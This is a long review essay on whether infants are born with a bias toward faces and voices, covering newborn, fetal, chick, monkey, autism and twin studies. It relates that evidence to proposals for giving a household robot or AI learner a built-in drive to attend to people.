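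The second mechanism, CONLERN, learns what faces look like in detail and takes over in the second month. Morton and Johnson place it in the cortex, and they place CONSPEC in older structures such as the superior colliculus, where Byrnes also puts his detector.

In the simplest version of the theory, the two mechanisms have no direct connection. CONSPEC turns the baby's head towards faces, and CONLERN, which could be an ordinary learning system, learns about faces because the baby ends up looking at them. This resembles a robot with a reflex that swings its camera towards people. Morton and Johnson also consider a version in which CONSPEC triggers learning in CONLERN whenever a face is in view. Their experiments can't distinguish between these versions, so they don't show whether a designer copying the infant should add a reflex or something that acts on learning directly.

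Other studies have found a similar dip. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies with still pictures report a preference for faces at birth, none between one and three months, and a consistent one after about three and a half months. The paper also notes that very young babies vary so much in alertness that studies could miss a real preference.

### Faces or top-heavy patterns

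A face has more detail in its upper half because it has two eyes above one mouth. Turning it upside down removes both this top-heaviness and the facial layout, so a baby who prefers the upright version could be responding to either. *Why Faces Are Not Special to Newborns* argues that the preference comes from general properties of newborn vision, and that later experience with faces makes this vision more specialised.

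Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002), in *Newborns' Preference for Faces*, distinguished between the two explanations by changing the positions of three black squares inside a white head shape. They showed pairs of these patterns side by side to babies one to four days old and measured how long the babies looked at each.

| First pattern | Second pattern | Seconds on first | Seconds on second | Babies who looked longer at the first |
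|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided, two squares above one | The same, upside down | 53.9 | 37.6 | 13 of 16 |
| Face layout | Lopsided, two squares above one | 41.1 | 34.7 | 9 of 15 |
| Upside-down face layout, high in the head | Face layout, low in the head | 44.2 | 22.9 | 12 of 15 |

In the first comparison, the babies preferred a top-heavy pattern that didn't look like a face. In the second, where both patterns were top-heavy, they showed no significant preference for the face layout. The experiment included only 15 babies, so it could have missed a modest preference, and Turati and colleagues advise caution about this result.

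In the third comparison, the babies looked nearly twice as long at the upside-down layout, which seems to be the strongest evidence against CONSPEC. But the proper layout was squeezed into the bottom of the head, with the eyes about where a mouth should be, so a detector tuned to eyes near the top of a head might miss it.

The same group found similar results with photographs. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (Simion and Di Giorgio, 2015) reports that newborns preferred a scrambled face with more features in the upper half over a real face. They also preferred shapes with more detail at the wider end, as in a face. One possible reason for the top-heavy preference is that the superior colliculus plays a large part in exploring the upper visual field, so newborns see better there.

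Work with a robot suggests how a preference for faces could arise by accident. In a model that Simion and Di Giorgio describe, the robot scores a pattern as more noticeable when the images from its two eyes match more closely. Face-like patterns scored well, even though the program contained no description of a face. The model also predicts newborns' preference for horizontal stripes over vertical ones, which is unrelated to people. A household robot with two cameras might therefore have a slight, unintended bias towards faces.

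The best evidence against the top-heavy account comes from reversing light and dark. When researchers showed newborns white features on a dark head, the babies no longer preferred the upright version, although it was just as top-heavy. With photographs, they preferred upright faces if the light came from above, as it usually does, and left shadows around the eyes. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that reversing the contrast might make any pattern harder for a newborn to see. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the test with patterns that don't resemble faces.

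Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, add evidence from electrical recordings of babies one to four days old. Their brains responded selectively to a face-like pattern but showed no general bias towards top-heavy patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the looking times Turati and colleagues measured, although a baby's brain could distinguish two patterns that the baby looks at for equally long.

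Kobylkov and Vallortigara also argue that top-heaviness alone can't explain the preference. Contrast, symmetry and the outline of the head also matter, so a general account needs several visual filters working together. Such a set of filters is hard to distinguish from a crude face detector. The remaining difference may mostly be whether the filters evolved because they find faces or for some other reason.

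Turati and colleagues suggested tracking the preferences for faces and for top-heavy patterns as babies get older. The tendency to follow faces disappears at about six weeks. If the preference for top-heavy patterns disappeared at the same time, one mechanism would probably produce both. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that by three months babies prefer faces but no longer prefer top-heavy geometric patterns. That is too late to settle the question, because babies have had time to learn about faces by then. A better test would follow the same babies through the first six weeks, using both faces and top-heavy patterns.

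### Speech, and what reaches the womb

In 2007 Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker reported that newborns also prefer speech to artificial sounds designed to resemble it. Across 38 experiments with 791 infants of various ages, researchers have found a medium-sized preference for speech over other sounds. The preference didn't vary clearly with age, language, or whether the other sound was a voice. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because there are signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

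For speech, testing babies a few minutes after birth doesn't rule out learning. A fetus can hear during the last months of pregnancy, so a newborn has already spent weeks listening to its mother's voice. The finding that the language makes little difference counts against a preference for the mother's language. But languages share features such as syllables and the rise and fall of the voice, and a fetus could have learned to recognise those.

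The evidence on speech therefore fits Cannell's view at least as well as Byrnes's, since speech is a large part of what a baby hears even before birth. To show that the preference needs no learning, researchers would need babies who had heard no speech in the womb. Babies born deaf can't take a listening test, so there is no obvious group to study.

This problem doesn't arise with faces, since a fetus has never seen one. In 2017, Vincent Reid and colleagues shone patterns of light through the mother's abdomen and watched the fetus on an ultrasound scan. According to *At First Sight*, from the International Congress of Infant Studies, fetuses in the last third of pregnancy turned their heads towards lights arranged like a face more than towards the same lights upside down. Anne Scheel and colleagues criticized the study's methods in 2018. It is hard to know what the fetus sees in any such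 experiment, because the three dots of light have to pass through muscle and fluid before they reach its eyes.

Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *At First Sight*, tracked fetuses' eye movements instead of their head movements. They report a preference for the face-like lights from 26 weeks of gestation, about when the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, connects to the cortex. At that age, fetuses with larger thalamic nuclei showed a stronger preference. The result supports the earlier study with a different measurement, but it is still uncertain what reaches the eye.

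If fetuses do prefer three dots with two at the top, they can't have learned to do so from looking at people. This would be important evidence that the bias is innate, but it wouldn't show whether the bias is toward faces or toward top-heavy patterns in general, because the dots are both face-like and top-heavy.

### Chicks that have never seen a hen

A newly hatched chick can walk, and researchers can keep it from seeing any other animal until the test begins. In many experiments, such chicks approached a stuffed jungle fowl (the wild relative of the chicken) rather than a red box. One study found that this preference appeared two to five hours after a chick had been handled, moved about or heard a hen's calls. The preference seems to require some general stimulation, but the chick doesn't have to see a hen.

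*The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) reviews experiments that narrowed down what attracts the chicks. The chicks were as interested in a fowl whose limbs were in the wrong places as in a normal one, and a head mounted on a box attracted them as much as the whole bird. A box covered with chopped-up pelt attracted them less. They also approached a stuffed polecat, a predator of chicks, as readily as a stuffed hen.

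Chicks also prefer drawings with the layout of a face, regardless of how many features are in the upper half, so top-heaviness doesn't explain their preference. Kobylkov and Vallortigara report that they and their colleagues have since recorded from individual neurons in young chicks that had never seen a face. Neurons in a higher brain area responded strongly to three blobs arranged as a face, and much less when the pattern was upside down or lopsided.

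These neurons show that at least one kind of animal has a detector for a particular arrangement of blobs before any experience, despite an old objection that such a detector would be too sophisticated to be innate. The finding may not extend to humans, since a chick has to follow its mother within hours of hatching and a human baby can't follow anyone.

Rosa Salva and colleagues showed chicks and human newborns the same photographs of human faces, alongside a patch of visual noise with similar colours and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. Chicks walked towards the face at one end of a runway, and newborns turned to it more and looked at it longer. This rules out colour and overall detail as explanations. However, a patch of noise doesn't look like an object at all, so the babies could have been responding to the face's structure without treating it as a face.

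Newly hatched tortoises also prefer face-like patterns, according to Kobylkov and Vallortigara. Tortoises don't look after their young, so a hatchling has little to gain from finding a parent. Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out that a face can also belong to a predator. This preference may have begun as a way to notice other animals of any kind, and only later become useful for learning from parents.

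### Monkeys raised without faces

Monkeys are much closer to humans, but experiments on them have produced conflicting results. Yoichi Sugita (2008) raised Japanese macaques for at least six months without letting them see a face. When first shown pictures, they preferred faces to objects and looked at human and monkey faces for equally long. This suggests a broad interest in faces that doesn't depend on having seen any.

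Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and later scanned their brains. A normal monkey's cortex contains several patches that respond mainly to faces. These monkeys hadn't developed the patches, and they showed no particular interest in looking at faces. The researchers took this as evidence that looking at faces isn't innate.

Arcaro's group explains the patches by the way a monkey's visual cortex is organised at birth. Neighbouring parts of the cortex receive signals from neighbouring parts of the eye, and one region handles the centre of the view. An infant monkey usually looks straight at faces, so that region is often exposed to them. Neurons there also respond well to curves like those in a face. On this account, the patches can form without any built-in information about faces.

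Kobylkov and Vallortigara think the evidence is compatible with an innate face detector. It could lie below the cortex, or consist of neurons too thinly scattered for a scanner to find. Monkeys raised normally began to look at faces before their face patches had formed, so something other than the patches must have drawn their attention. A long period without faces might also damage a system that depends on exposure to them.

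The two-process theory offers a similar explanation: if CONSPEC works only briefly after birth, Arcaro's monkeys could have lost it before they had any faces to learn from. But Sugita's monkeys also went a long time without seeing faces and were still interested in them, so this can't explain both results. Testing monkeys in their first days, before deprivation can have an effect, would be more informative than another study of older ones.

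### Training before birth

James Bednar and Risto Miikkulainen proposed in *Learning Innate Face Preferences* (2003) that a fetus could also learn about face-like patterns without seeing anything. A developing brain produces bursts of activity on its own, for example during the kind of sleep in which adults dream. To the visual system, this activity may look much like signals from the eyes. If some of it is laid out roughly like a face, an ordinary learning system could come to respond to faces before encountering one.

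Bednar and Miikkulainen tested the idea in a simulated visual system. They first trained it on internally generated patterns, then showed it drawings and photographs. The system had acquired preferences like those of newborns, and could then learn from real faces in the same part of the network. The simulation shows that the process could work, but not that a real fetus's brain produces suitable patterns, which would be very difficult to observe. If the preference exists at 26 weeks, as Ronga and colleagues report, the training would also have to be well advanced by then.

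A preference acquired in this way would be both innate and learned. Morton and Johnson call an ability innate if it arises without specific input from the environment after birth, as this one would. But the network would also have learned it from examples, just as it later learns about a mother's face, though in this case the genes would specify the examples.

Self-generated examples would also weaken Byrnes's argument that a built-in reaction to people needs a detector outside the cortex, because the genes wouldn't have to specify which neurons end up responding to faces. Similarly, an engineer could train the robot's vision on patterns of three blobs before switching the robot on in the kitchen. It would start with a bias towards faces, even though its reward function didn't include them and it had no separate face detector.

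### How specific the bias is

Newborns' preference for faces isn't limited to human ones. Simion and Di Giorgio report that newborns looked equally at human and monkey faces when researchers matched the pictures for contrast and detail. By three months, babies preferred the human face. Morton and Johnson also mention a checkerboard, designed to suit newborn eyesight as well as possible, that attracted babies far more strongly than a drawing of a face.

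Learning may already be narrowing the preference within a few days of birth. *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation* (2026) reports that White babies in France, aged two to five days, strongly preferred pictures of adults' faces to pictures of newborns' faces when the faces were White and upright. They showed no such preference when the faces were Chinese or upside down. Chinese and White adults have the same arrangement of eyes and mouth, so a built-in template for that arrangement can't easily explain the difference. The babies had probably begun to learn what the adults around them looked like.

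That experiment, with groups of about 22 babies, compared faces only with other faces, so the babies' general interest in faces could still have been innate. But its result makes any study of babies several days old harder to interpret, including the studies of top-heavy patterns and the electrical recordings. Turati and colleagues acknowledged that a few days of seeing faces might have taught the babies in their own study to like other top-heavy things.

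The cleanest evidence comes from babies in their first hour and from chicks that have never seen a face. Together they make it very likely that humans are born with a bias towards faces over most of what surrounds them. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reach the same conclusion in their review, although they consider its basis in the brain unknown. It is much less certain how specific the bias is to faces. In chicks it depends on the layout of a face, while in humans a more general preference for certain patterns could still explain much of the evidence.

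Byrnes's argument doesn't need the bias to be very specific, since he expects the detector to be crude. A preference for top-heavy patterns would be enough in a home where faces are the most common top-heavy things that move. But this preference might not count as a social-attention drive if it were only a side effect of how newborns see. Morton and Johnson point out that, even then, natural selection could have shaped newborn eyesight to favour faces.

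## Whether human learning depends on attention to people

A newborn might learn about people just as well without a preference for faces, because adults feed it, carry it and talk to it whether or not it is looking at them. Whether the preference matters depends on how much of a baby's view people take up anyway, and on what happens to children who look at people less than most.

### What infants have in front of them

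Cannell's account relies on people being a large part of an infant's surroundings. Psychologists can check this by putting small cameras on infants' heads. For *Why are Faces Denser in the Visual Experiences of Younger Than Older Infants?* (2017), Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith first asked the parents of 84 children aged 3 to 24 months to note every half hour who was in the room. At every age, somebody was there at least 95% of the time the child was awake. The researchers then took one frame every five seconds from 151 hours of video from head cameras worn by 36 children aged 1 to 24 months.

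| What the camera recorded | Youngest children | Oldest children |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of another person | About 40% of frames | About 40% of frames |
| A face | 23% of frames (up to 3 months) | 9% of frames (over 18 months) |
| Views of people that included a face | 65% (up to 2 months) | 25% (over 18 months) |

As children grow, they still see people but see less of their faces. In *From faces to hands* (2016), the same three psychologists found that children see more of people's hands instead, usually touching an object. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that over 85% of these hands are handling something. This fits Byrnes's argument, which needs attention to lead from faces to objects such as kettles, but it fits equally well with attention leading from objects to people.

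The camera turns with the child's head, so these recordings can't separate what the surroundings provide from where the child looks. A face may fill the picture because a parent has leaned over the cot or because the baby keeps looking at it. Very young babies can hardly turn their heads, so their parents decide much of what they see. Jayaraman and colleagues can't tell whether faces later become rarer because parents behave differently or because children look elsewhere, though they suspect both.

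They also suggest that evolution may have shaped parents as well as babies, by giving adults an urge to put their faces in front of infants. If so, the human drive for social attention is partly in the adults. A designer who gave a robot only the infant's part of the drive might find that it works less well than expected, because the robot's owners may feel no urge to put their faces in front of it.

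A camera's field of view can distort measurements of how often children see faces. Nikolov and D'Souza (2026), in *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, recorded 29 children aged 2 to 30 months playing at home, using a camera that covered 116 degrees vertically, compared with 41 for Jayaraman and colleagues' camera. In the middle third of the wider view, faces became much rarer during early infancy, then slightly more common after the first birthday. In the top third, they became more common and then rarer again during the second year. A narrower camera would have missed many of the faces at the top, so part of the reported decline could mean only that adults were standing up.

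Still, the recordings support Cannell on the main point, since somebody is nearly always close enough for an infant to see, whatever the infant prefers to look at. They also show that infants have much else to look at. Even for the youngest babies, more than three quarters of the frames contained no face.

### A network that learned words from one child's video

A neural network with no built-in drive to attend to people can learn something from such recordings. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one on 61 hours of head-camera video from a single child aged 6 to 25 months, along with transcripts of what adults said to the child.

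The network learned by matching. It gave every pairing of a frame and an utterance a score, and training raised the scores of pairs that had really occurred together. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for frame $i$ and utterance $j$, then, leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty for frame $i$ is

$$\text{loss}_i = -\log_2 \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

If four candidate utterances have equal scores, the loss is two bits. If the right utterance scores 2 and the others score 0, the loss falls to about half a bit. Training reduces this loss, so a frame showing a ball comes to score highly with "look at the ball", and the formula is the same whether the frame shows a ball, a face or a carpet.

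Vong's team tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and it could apply some words to examples it hadn't seen. So a general learning method can pick up the names of everyday things from a small part of one child's experience, without a built-in drive to pay attention to people.

The network learned much less than a two-year-old knows. It matched words to pictures but didn't learn to hold a conversation or ask for the ball. It also received written words, so someone had already separated the speech from background noise. The child had aimed the camera, so any innate bias the child had towards people would have shaped the video. The network may therefore have benefited from such a bias even though it had no built-in drive to attend to people.

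Later work has dealt with other doubts. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Brenden Lake used automatic transcription to get about seven times as much data, from all three children in the same collection of recordings. The results held for each child and for several network designs. Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that such networks learn too differently from children for us to learn anything about children from them. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) responds with a network that goes through the recordings once, in the order they happened, as a child does. The network still learned which words went with which things.

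A built-in bias can help such a learner even if it isn't social. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, point out that parents often name a thing shortly before or after it comes into view. Their program picks out the objects in the video, follows them for a short time around each utterance, and matches the words to the objects instead of to whole frames. This raised accuracy on one of the standard tests by 2.6 percentage points over Vong's network. Testing Byrnes's view would require comparing networks with and without a bias towards the speaker's face or gaze direction.

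### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

The best-known evidence that infants need other people to learn comes from an experiment on speech sounds. Babies are born able to distinguish the sounds of many languages, but between 6 and 12 months they get much worse at distinguishing the ones they don't hear. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in nine-month-old American babies from English-speaking homes.

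Each baby came to the laboratory for twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. For one group, Mandarin speakers read from picture books and played with toys, looking the babies in the eye and calling them by name. A second group had the same kind of session in English. A third group watched the Mandarin speakers and materials on a DVD, and a fourth heard only the sound.

Afterwards the researchers played a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to a similar one. If a baby turned its head at the change, a mechanical bear banged a drum or a toy monkey played the cymbals. A baby that couldn't hear the difference would score about 50%.

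| Group | Babies who finished | Mandarin syllables heard, on average | Attention (1 to 5) | Score on the Mandarin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 | 33,120 | 3.5 | 65.7% |
| Live English | 11 | None | 3.6 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin video | 15 | About 50,000 | 2.8 | No better than live English |
| Mandarin sound only | 13 | About 50,000 | 1.5 | No better than live English |

The babies who met the speakers did as well as babies of a similar age in Taiwan. Those who got recordings heard 50% more syllables but showed no sign of having learned anything. Kuhl later generalized from this result in *Is speech learning ‘gated’ by the social brain?*, which proposes that the earliest stage of learning a language "requires social interaction".

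But the experiment didn't compare babies who attend to people with babies who don't. The video showed a close-up of a speaker who seemed to look straight at the baby. In *Language and the Social Brain*, Kuhl recalls that her students bet on the DVD because the babies stared at the screen and crawled up to it. The babies were rated as less attentive to the video than to the live speaker, which may account for some of the difference in learning. Yet the babies who watched the video paid much more attention than those who only heard the sound, and they learned no more. So a robot could watch faces diligently and still learn little from them.

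A live speaker also reacts to the baby, whereas the baby can't influence a DVD. This fits Cannell's account rather well. Kuhl and colleagues mention a similar case in songbirds. Young zebra finches normally need contact with an adult to learn its song, but they can learn from recordings if they press a key to play them. The key gives the bird some control and makes it take an active part, even though no other bird is there.

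In a later study, Conboy and her colleagues (2015) watched where babies looked during sessions with live Spanish tutors. The babies' eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of shared attention, predicted how well their brains distinguished Spanish sounds at eleven months. This result bears more directly on attention, but it is a correlation. Some babies may, for the same underlying reason, be quick both to follow a tutor's gaze and to learn sounds.

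Other babies can help too. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes an experiment by Kuhl, Sarah Roseberry Lytle and Adrian Garcia-Sierra in which infants learned more from foreign-language videos when another baby was with them, even though that baby couldn't teach them the language. The researchers think that company makes infants more alert, and that alert infants learn more from whatever is happening. In the 2003 experiment, the babies in the live sessions sat in groups of up to three, so some of their advantage may have come from one another's company.

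*Let's Chat* reports that a responsive person on a screen wasn't enough to help toddlers learn words from video. Such a person should have helped if live speakers help because they respond. The paper mentions that an adult sitting beside the child may also influence learning, by affecting whether the child treats the person on the screen as a partner.

Some kinds of learning don't seem to need a live person. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, babies of eight to ten months regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after watching videos every day for three weeks. One-year-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home during their parents' usual routines. Older children do learn words from television. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development*, a review of research on children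 aged 3 to 11, lists many experiments in which they did.

Kuhl's result therefore seems to hold for one kind of learning at an early age, after about five hours of exposure. Five hundred hours of recordings might have worked. Still, the babies failed at nine months while older children succeed, which fits Byrnes's suggestion that a drive's help matters most at the start.

### Attention to people in autism

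If some children attend less to people from early on, their development might show what such attention is for. Researchers have looked to autism for this evidence, but it needs careful handling because autistic people vary widely. Some speak early and fluently, others never speak, and they differ just as much in how they get on with other people.

Most of the infant studies follow babies who have an autistic older sibling. Close to 20% of these babies will be autistic, compared with a little over 1% of the population, according to Jones, Venema and colleagues (2016) in *Reduced engagement with social stimuli in 6-month-old infants with later autism*. Researchers can record all the babies and find out years later which were diagnosed.

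In 2013, Warren Jones and Ami Klin studied where babies aged two to six months looked while watching videos of everyday childhood scenes. According to Sarrett and Rommelfanger's 2015 commentary on the study, *Attention to Eyes Is Present but in Decline*, the babies who were later diagnosed with autism looked less at eyes and more at mouths. They also looked more at objects than at people. The sample was small.

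The title of Jones and Klin's paper describes the babies' attention to eyes as "present but in decline". Di Giorgio, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2021) describe a disagreement about when this difference in attention begins in *Abnormal visual attention to simple social stimuli in 4-month-old infants*. Some researchers think it is there at birth, while others think it appears at two to three months, when the cortex takes over from the older brain structures that guide a newborn's gaze. A decline after the second month fits the later date better. If that date is right, these children had the newborn bias and still developed differently, so the bias can't be sufficient for typical social development, though their case doesn't show whether it is necessary.

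The difference also depends on what the other person is doing. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* describes a study in which babies later diagnosed with autism looked less at an adult's face than other babies did, mostly when the adult was talking or tickling. The difference was smaller when the adult sang or played with a toy. Toddlers later diagnosed with autism looked at faces more when the interaction was predictable, and earlier studies suggest it also helps if the adult responds immediately to what the child does.

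A lack of interest in people wouldn't easily explain this pattern. A learner rewarded for learning progress would show a similar pattern if tickling were too unpredictable to learn from and a familiar song were not. That is a guess. Another explanation, given in the review, is that talking and tickling may be more arousing. In either case, changing how people behave could affect a child's attention as much as a stronger drive would.

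The theory closest to Byrnes's is the social-motivation theory of autism, which Coralie Chevallier and colleagues proposed in 2012. According to the theory, autistic children find other people less rewarding from early in life, so they pay less attention to them and get less practice at understanding them, which leads to difficulties with social reasoning. If the theory is correct, a weak drive early in life has large effects later, much as Byrnes would predict for a machine without the drive.

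Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar challenged the theory's first step in 2019. They argued that researchers infer autistic people's lack of interest in others from behaviour such as avoiding eye contact, seldom pointing, repeating other people's words or flapping the hands, all of which has other explanations. Many autistic people have written that they want company. Some find eye contact overwhelming, or look away to help them listen. A person can attend closely to somebody without looking at them, just as the household robot can record a conversation with its camera facing the wall.

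This objection also weakens autism as a test of Byrnes's claim. Eye-tracking measures where a child looks, and if that is a poor guide to what interests the child, nobody knows which autistic children, if any, have a weaker social-attention drive.

### What twins can and can't show

Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike, genes probably contribute. In 2017 John Constantino and colleagues tracked the eyes of twins aged 18 to 24 months as they watched social scenes. *The developing visual system* reports a correlation of 0.91 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. The most heritable feature was how much a child looked at eyes and mouths. In another study, of five-month-olds, genes accounted for an estimated 57% of the variation in preference for eyes.

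A rough rule for turning twin correlations into heritability, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences, is

$$\text{heritability} \approx 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}}).$$

For Constantino's toddlers this gives $2 \times (0.91 - 0.35) = 1.12$, which is impossible, because a share can't exceed 1. The rule assumes that the effects of separate genes add up, and either that assumption fails here or chance has exaggerated the gap. Genes still clearly have an influence, but its exact size is uncertain.

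The high heritability of looking at eyes does not establish that children have an innate drive to look at faces. Heritability concerns differences between people, so a drive that was equally strong in every child would have a heritability of zero. Genes could affect how much each child looks at eyes through such a drive, through control of the eye muscles or through the speed at which the child learns. *The developing visual system* also reports that genes account for about half the variation in visual abilities that have nothing to do with people, such as joining up the pieces of a broken outline.

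A preference for eyes over mouths also differs from an interest in people over objects. *Infants’ looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation* is more relevant because it studies how much infants prefer faces to other things. It links differences in this preference to genetic variation, but doesn't show what would happen to a child without the preference.

### Languages learned from screens, and words learned from letters

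Some children learn language in a way that has little to do with watching a parent's face. Researchers have described autistic children who speak a foreign language fluently although nobody in the family uses it, and who learned it mainly from videos and games. This is usually called unexpected bilingualism. *Screen language dominance* is a case study of somebody who says, "my memory is completely English, but I speak Swedish". It warns against treating the phenomenon as peculiar to autism, since non-autistic children in Swedish preschools also use English with one another, and few researchers have measured how much of a language such children can learn from screens.

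Children can also start learning language from print. *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do with them?* draws on interviews with parents. For fourteen of the autistic children, the first spoken word was the name of a letter or a word they had read. Ten had begun to read without being taught, according to their parents. One mother was surprised that her son used complex words she never used, and another parent said her child's language was so formal that he "talked like a book".

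Many autistic people also take a strong interest in technical systems, such as trains or computers. *Attentional Engagement and Disengagement Differences for Circumscribed Interest Objects* notes evidence that autistic people pay more attention than others to some nonsocial subjects. A child who studies trains for years will learn a lot about technology without starting from an interest in faces.

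These cases count against the idea that learning must begin with face-to-face interaction, and they suggest that Kuhl's "requires" is too strong for language in general. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes. A child who watches English cartoons for hours is listening to people's voices and following what characters do, which a speech detector would reward. The children also had families who talked to them, so their learning can't be credited to the screen alone. They lacked a particular kind of contact, but they still had an immense supply of cartoons, letters and trains that other people had made and somebody had put within reach.

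### Heyes's starter kit

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that several abilities that look like human instincts are skills children learn from other people, and that a slight bias towards people plays a large part in this learning. Her model is reading, which is too recent to have evolved genetically but still changes how the brain works. Heyes thinks that imitation and the ability to work out what others are thinking developed in the same way, and she makes a similar case for language.

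In her view, genes provide only a small starter kit. Humans tolerate one another more than other apes do, and find company more rewarding. They attend readily to faces and voices from birth. They also have stronger versions of general abilities that other animals share, such as learning by association, memory and self-control. The early attention to faces and voices ensures that humans use these general abilities to learn from people who already know things.

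This is very close to Byrnes's design, which combines a crude detector with a powerful general learner. Heyes gives a better reason than Byrnes does for expecting the detector to matter. A child who ignored adults might still discover that rattles make a noise, but would miss skills that took many generations to develop and that no child could invent alone. A group whose children all ignored adults would eventually lose those skills.

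However, her argument is about how a whole population passes on what it knows, and the kit has several parts that evolved together. It doesn't follow that one child without the attentional bias would fail to learn, if the adults were patient and the child had the rest of the kit. An AI's designers can also pass on culture by loading a library into a machine that has never seen a face, which wasn't possible when the human kit evolved.

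### What nobody can test on a child

A direct test of whether babies need a bias toward people in order to learn would remove that bias from a baby and change nothing else. This would be unethical, and nobody knows how to do it. Illness or misfortune sometimes removes some of the people from a baby's experience, but that is different from removing the bias.

Babies born with dense cataracts can't see faces until surgeons operate. Jayaraman and colleagues describe research on children who spent their first two to six months this way. The children had permanent trouble perceiving how the features of a face fit together, though this became evident only years later. Children who have less experience of faces because they live in institutions also show lasting effects on how they process them. This is the strongest evidence in the literature that some part of early exposure to people is necessary,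 but it only shows a need for it in developing one visual skill. Even for that skill, the need for early exposure is uncertain. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that adults may not put their faces as close to an older baby as to a newborn, so the children may have had less experience of faces than usual as well as having it later.

Children who are blind from birth learn to talk, and many become scholars or engineers, so looking at faces can't be necessary for language or general intelligence in humans. But blind children can still attend to voices and touch, so this evidence doesn't rule out a need for the broader drive that Byrnes has in mind, which includes attention to speech.

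All these cases remove what the child could have attended to without changing the child's bias toward people. Studies of autism don't isolate the bias either, because autistic children may differ from others in their senses and movements as well as in what attracts their attention. In Conboy's study, differences in how babies used their eyes were associated with how quickly they learned one set of sounds, and none of the other research shows more than this about attention itself.

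Parents make it harder to tell whether learning depends on a baby's bias toward looking at people. A mother whose baby looks away often leans in, raises her voice or shakes a toy beside her face until the baby looks back. If one baby had a much weaker bias than another, its family might compensate without noticing, and the two children would end up knowing much the same about people.
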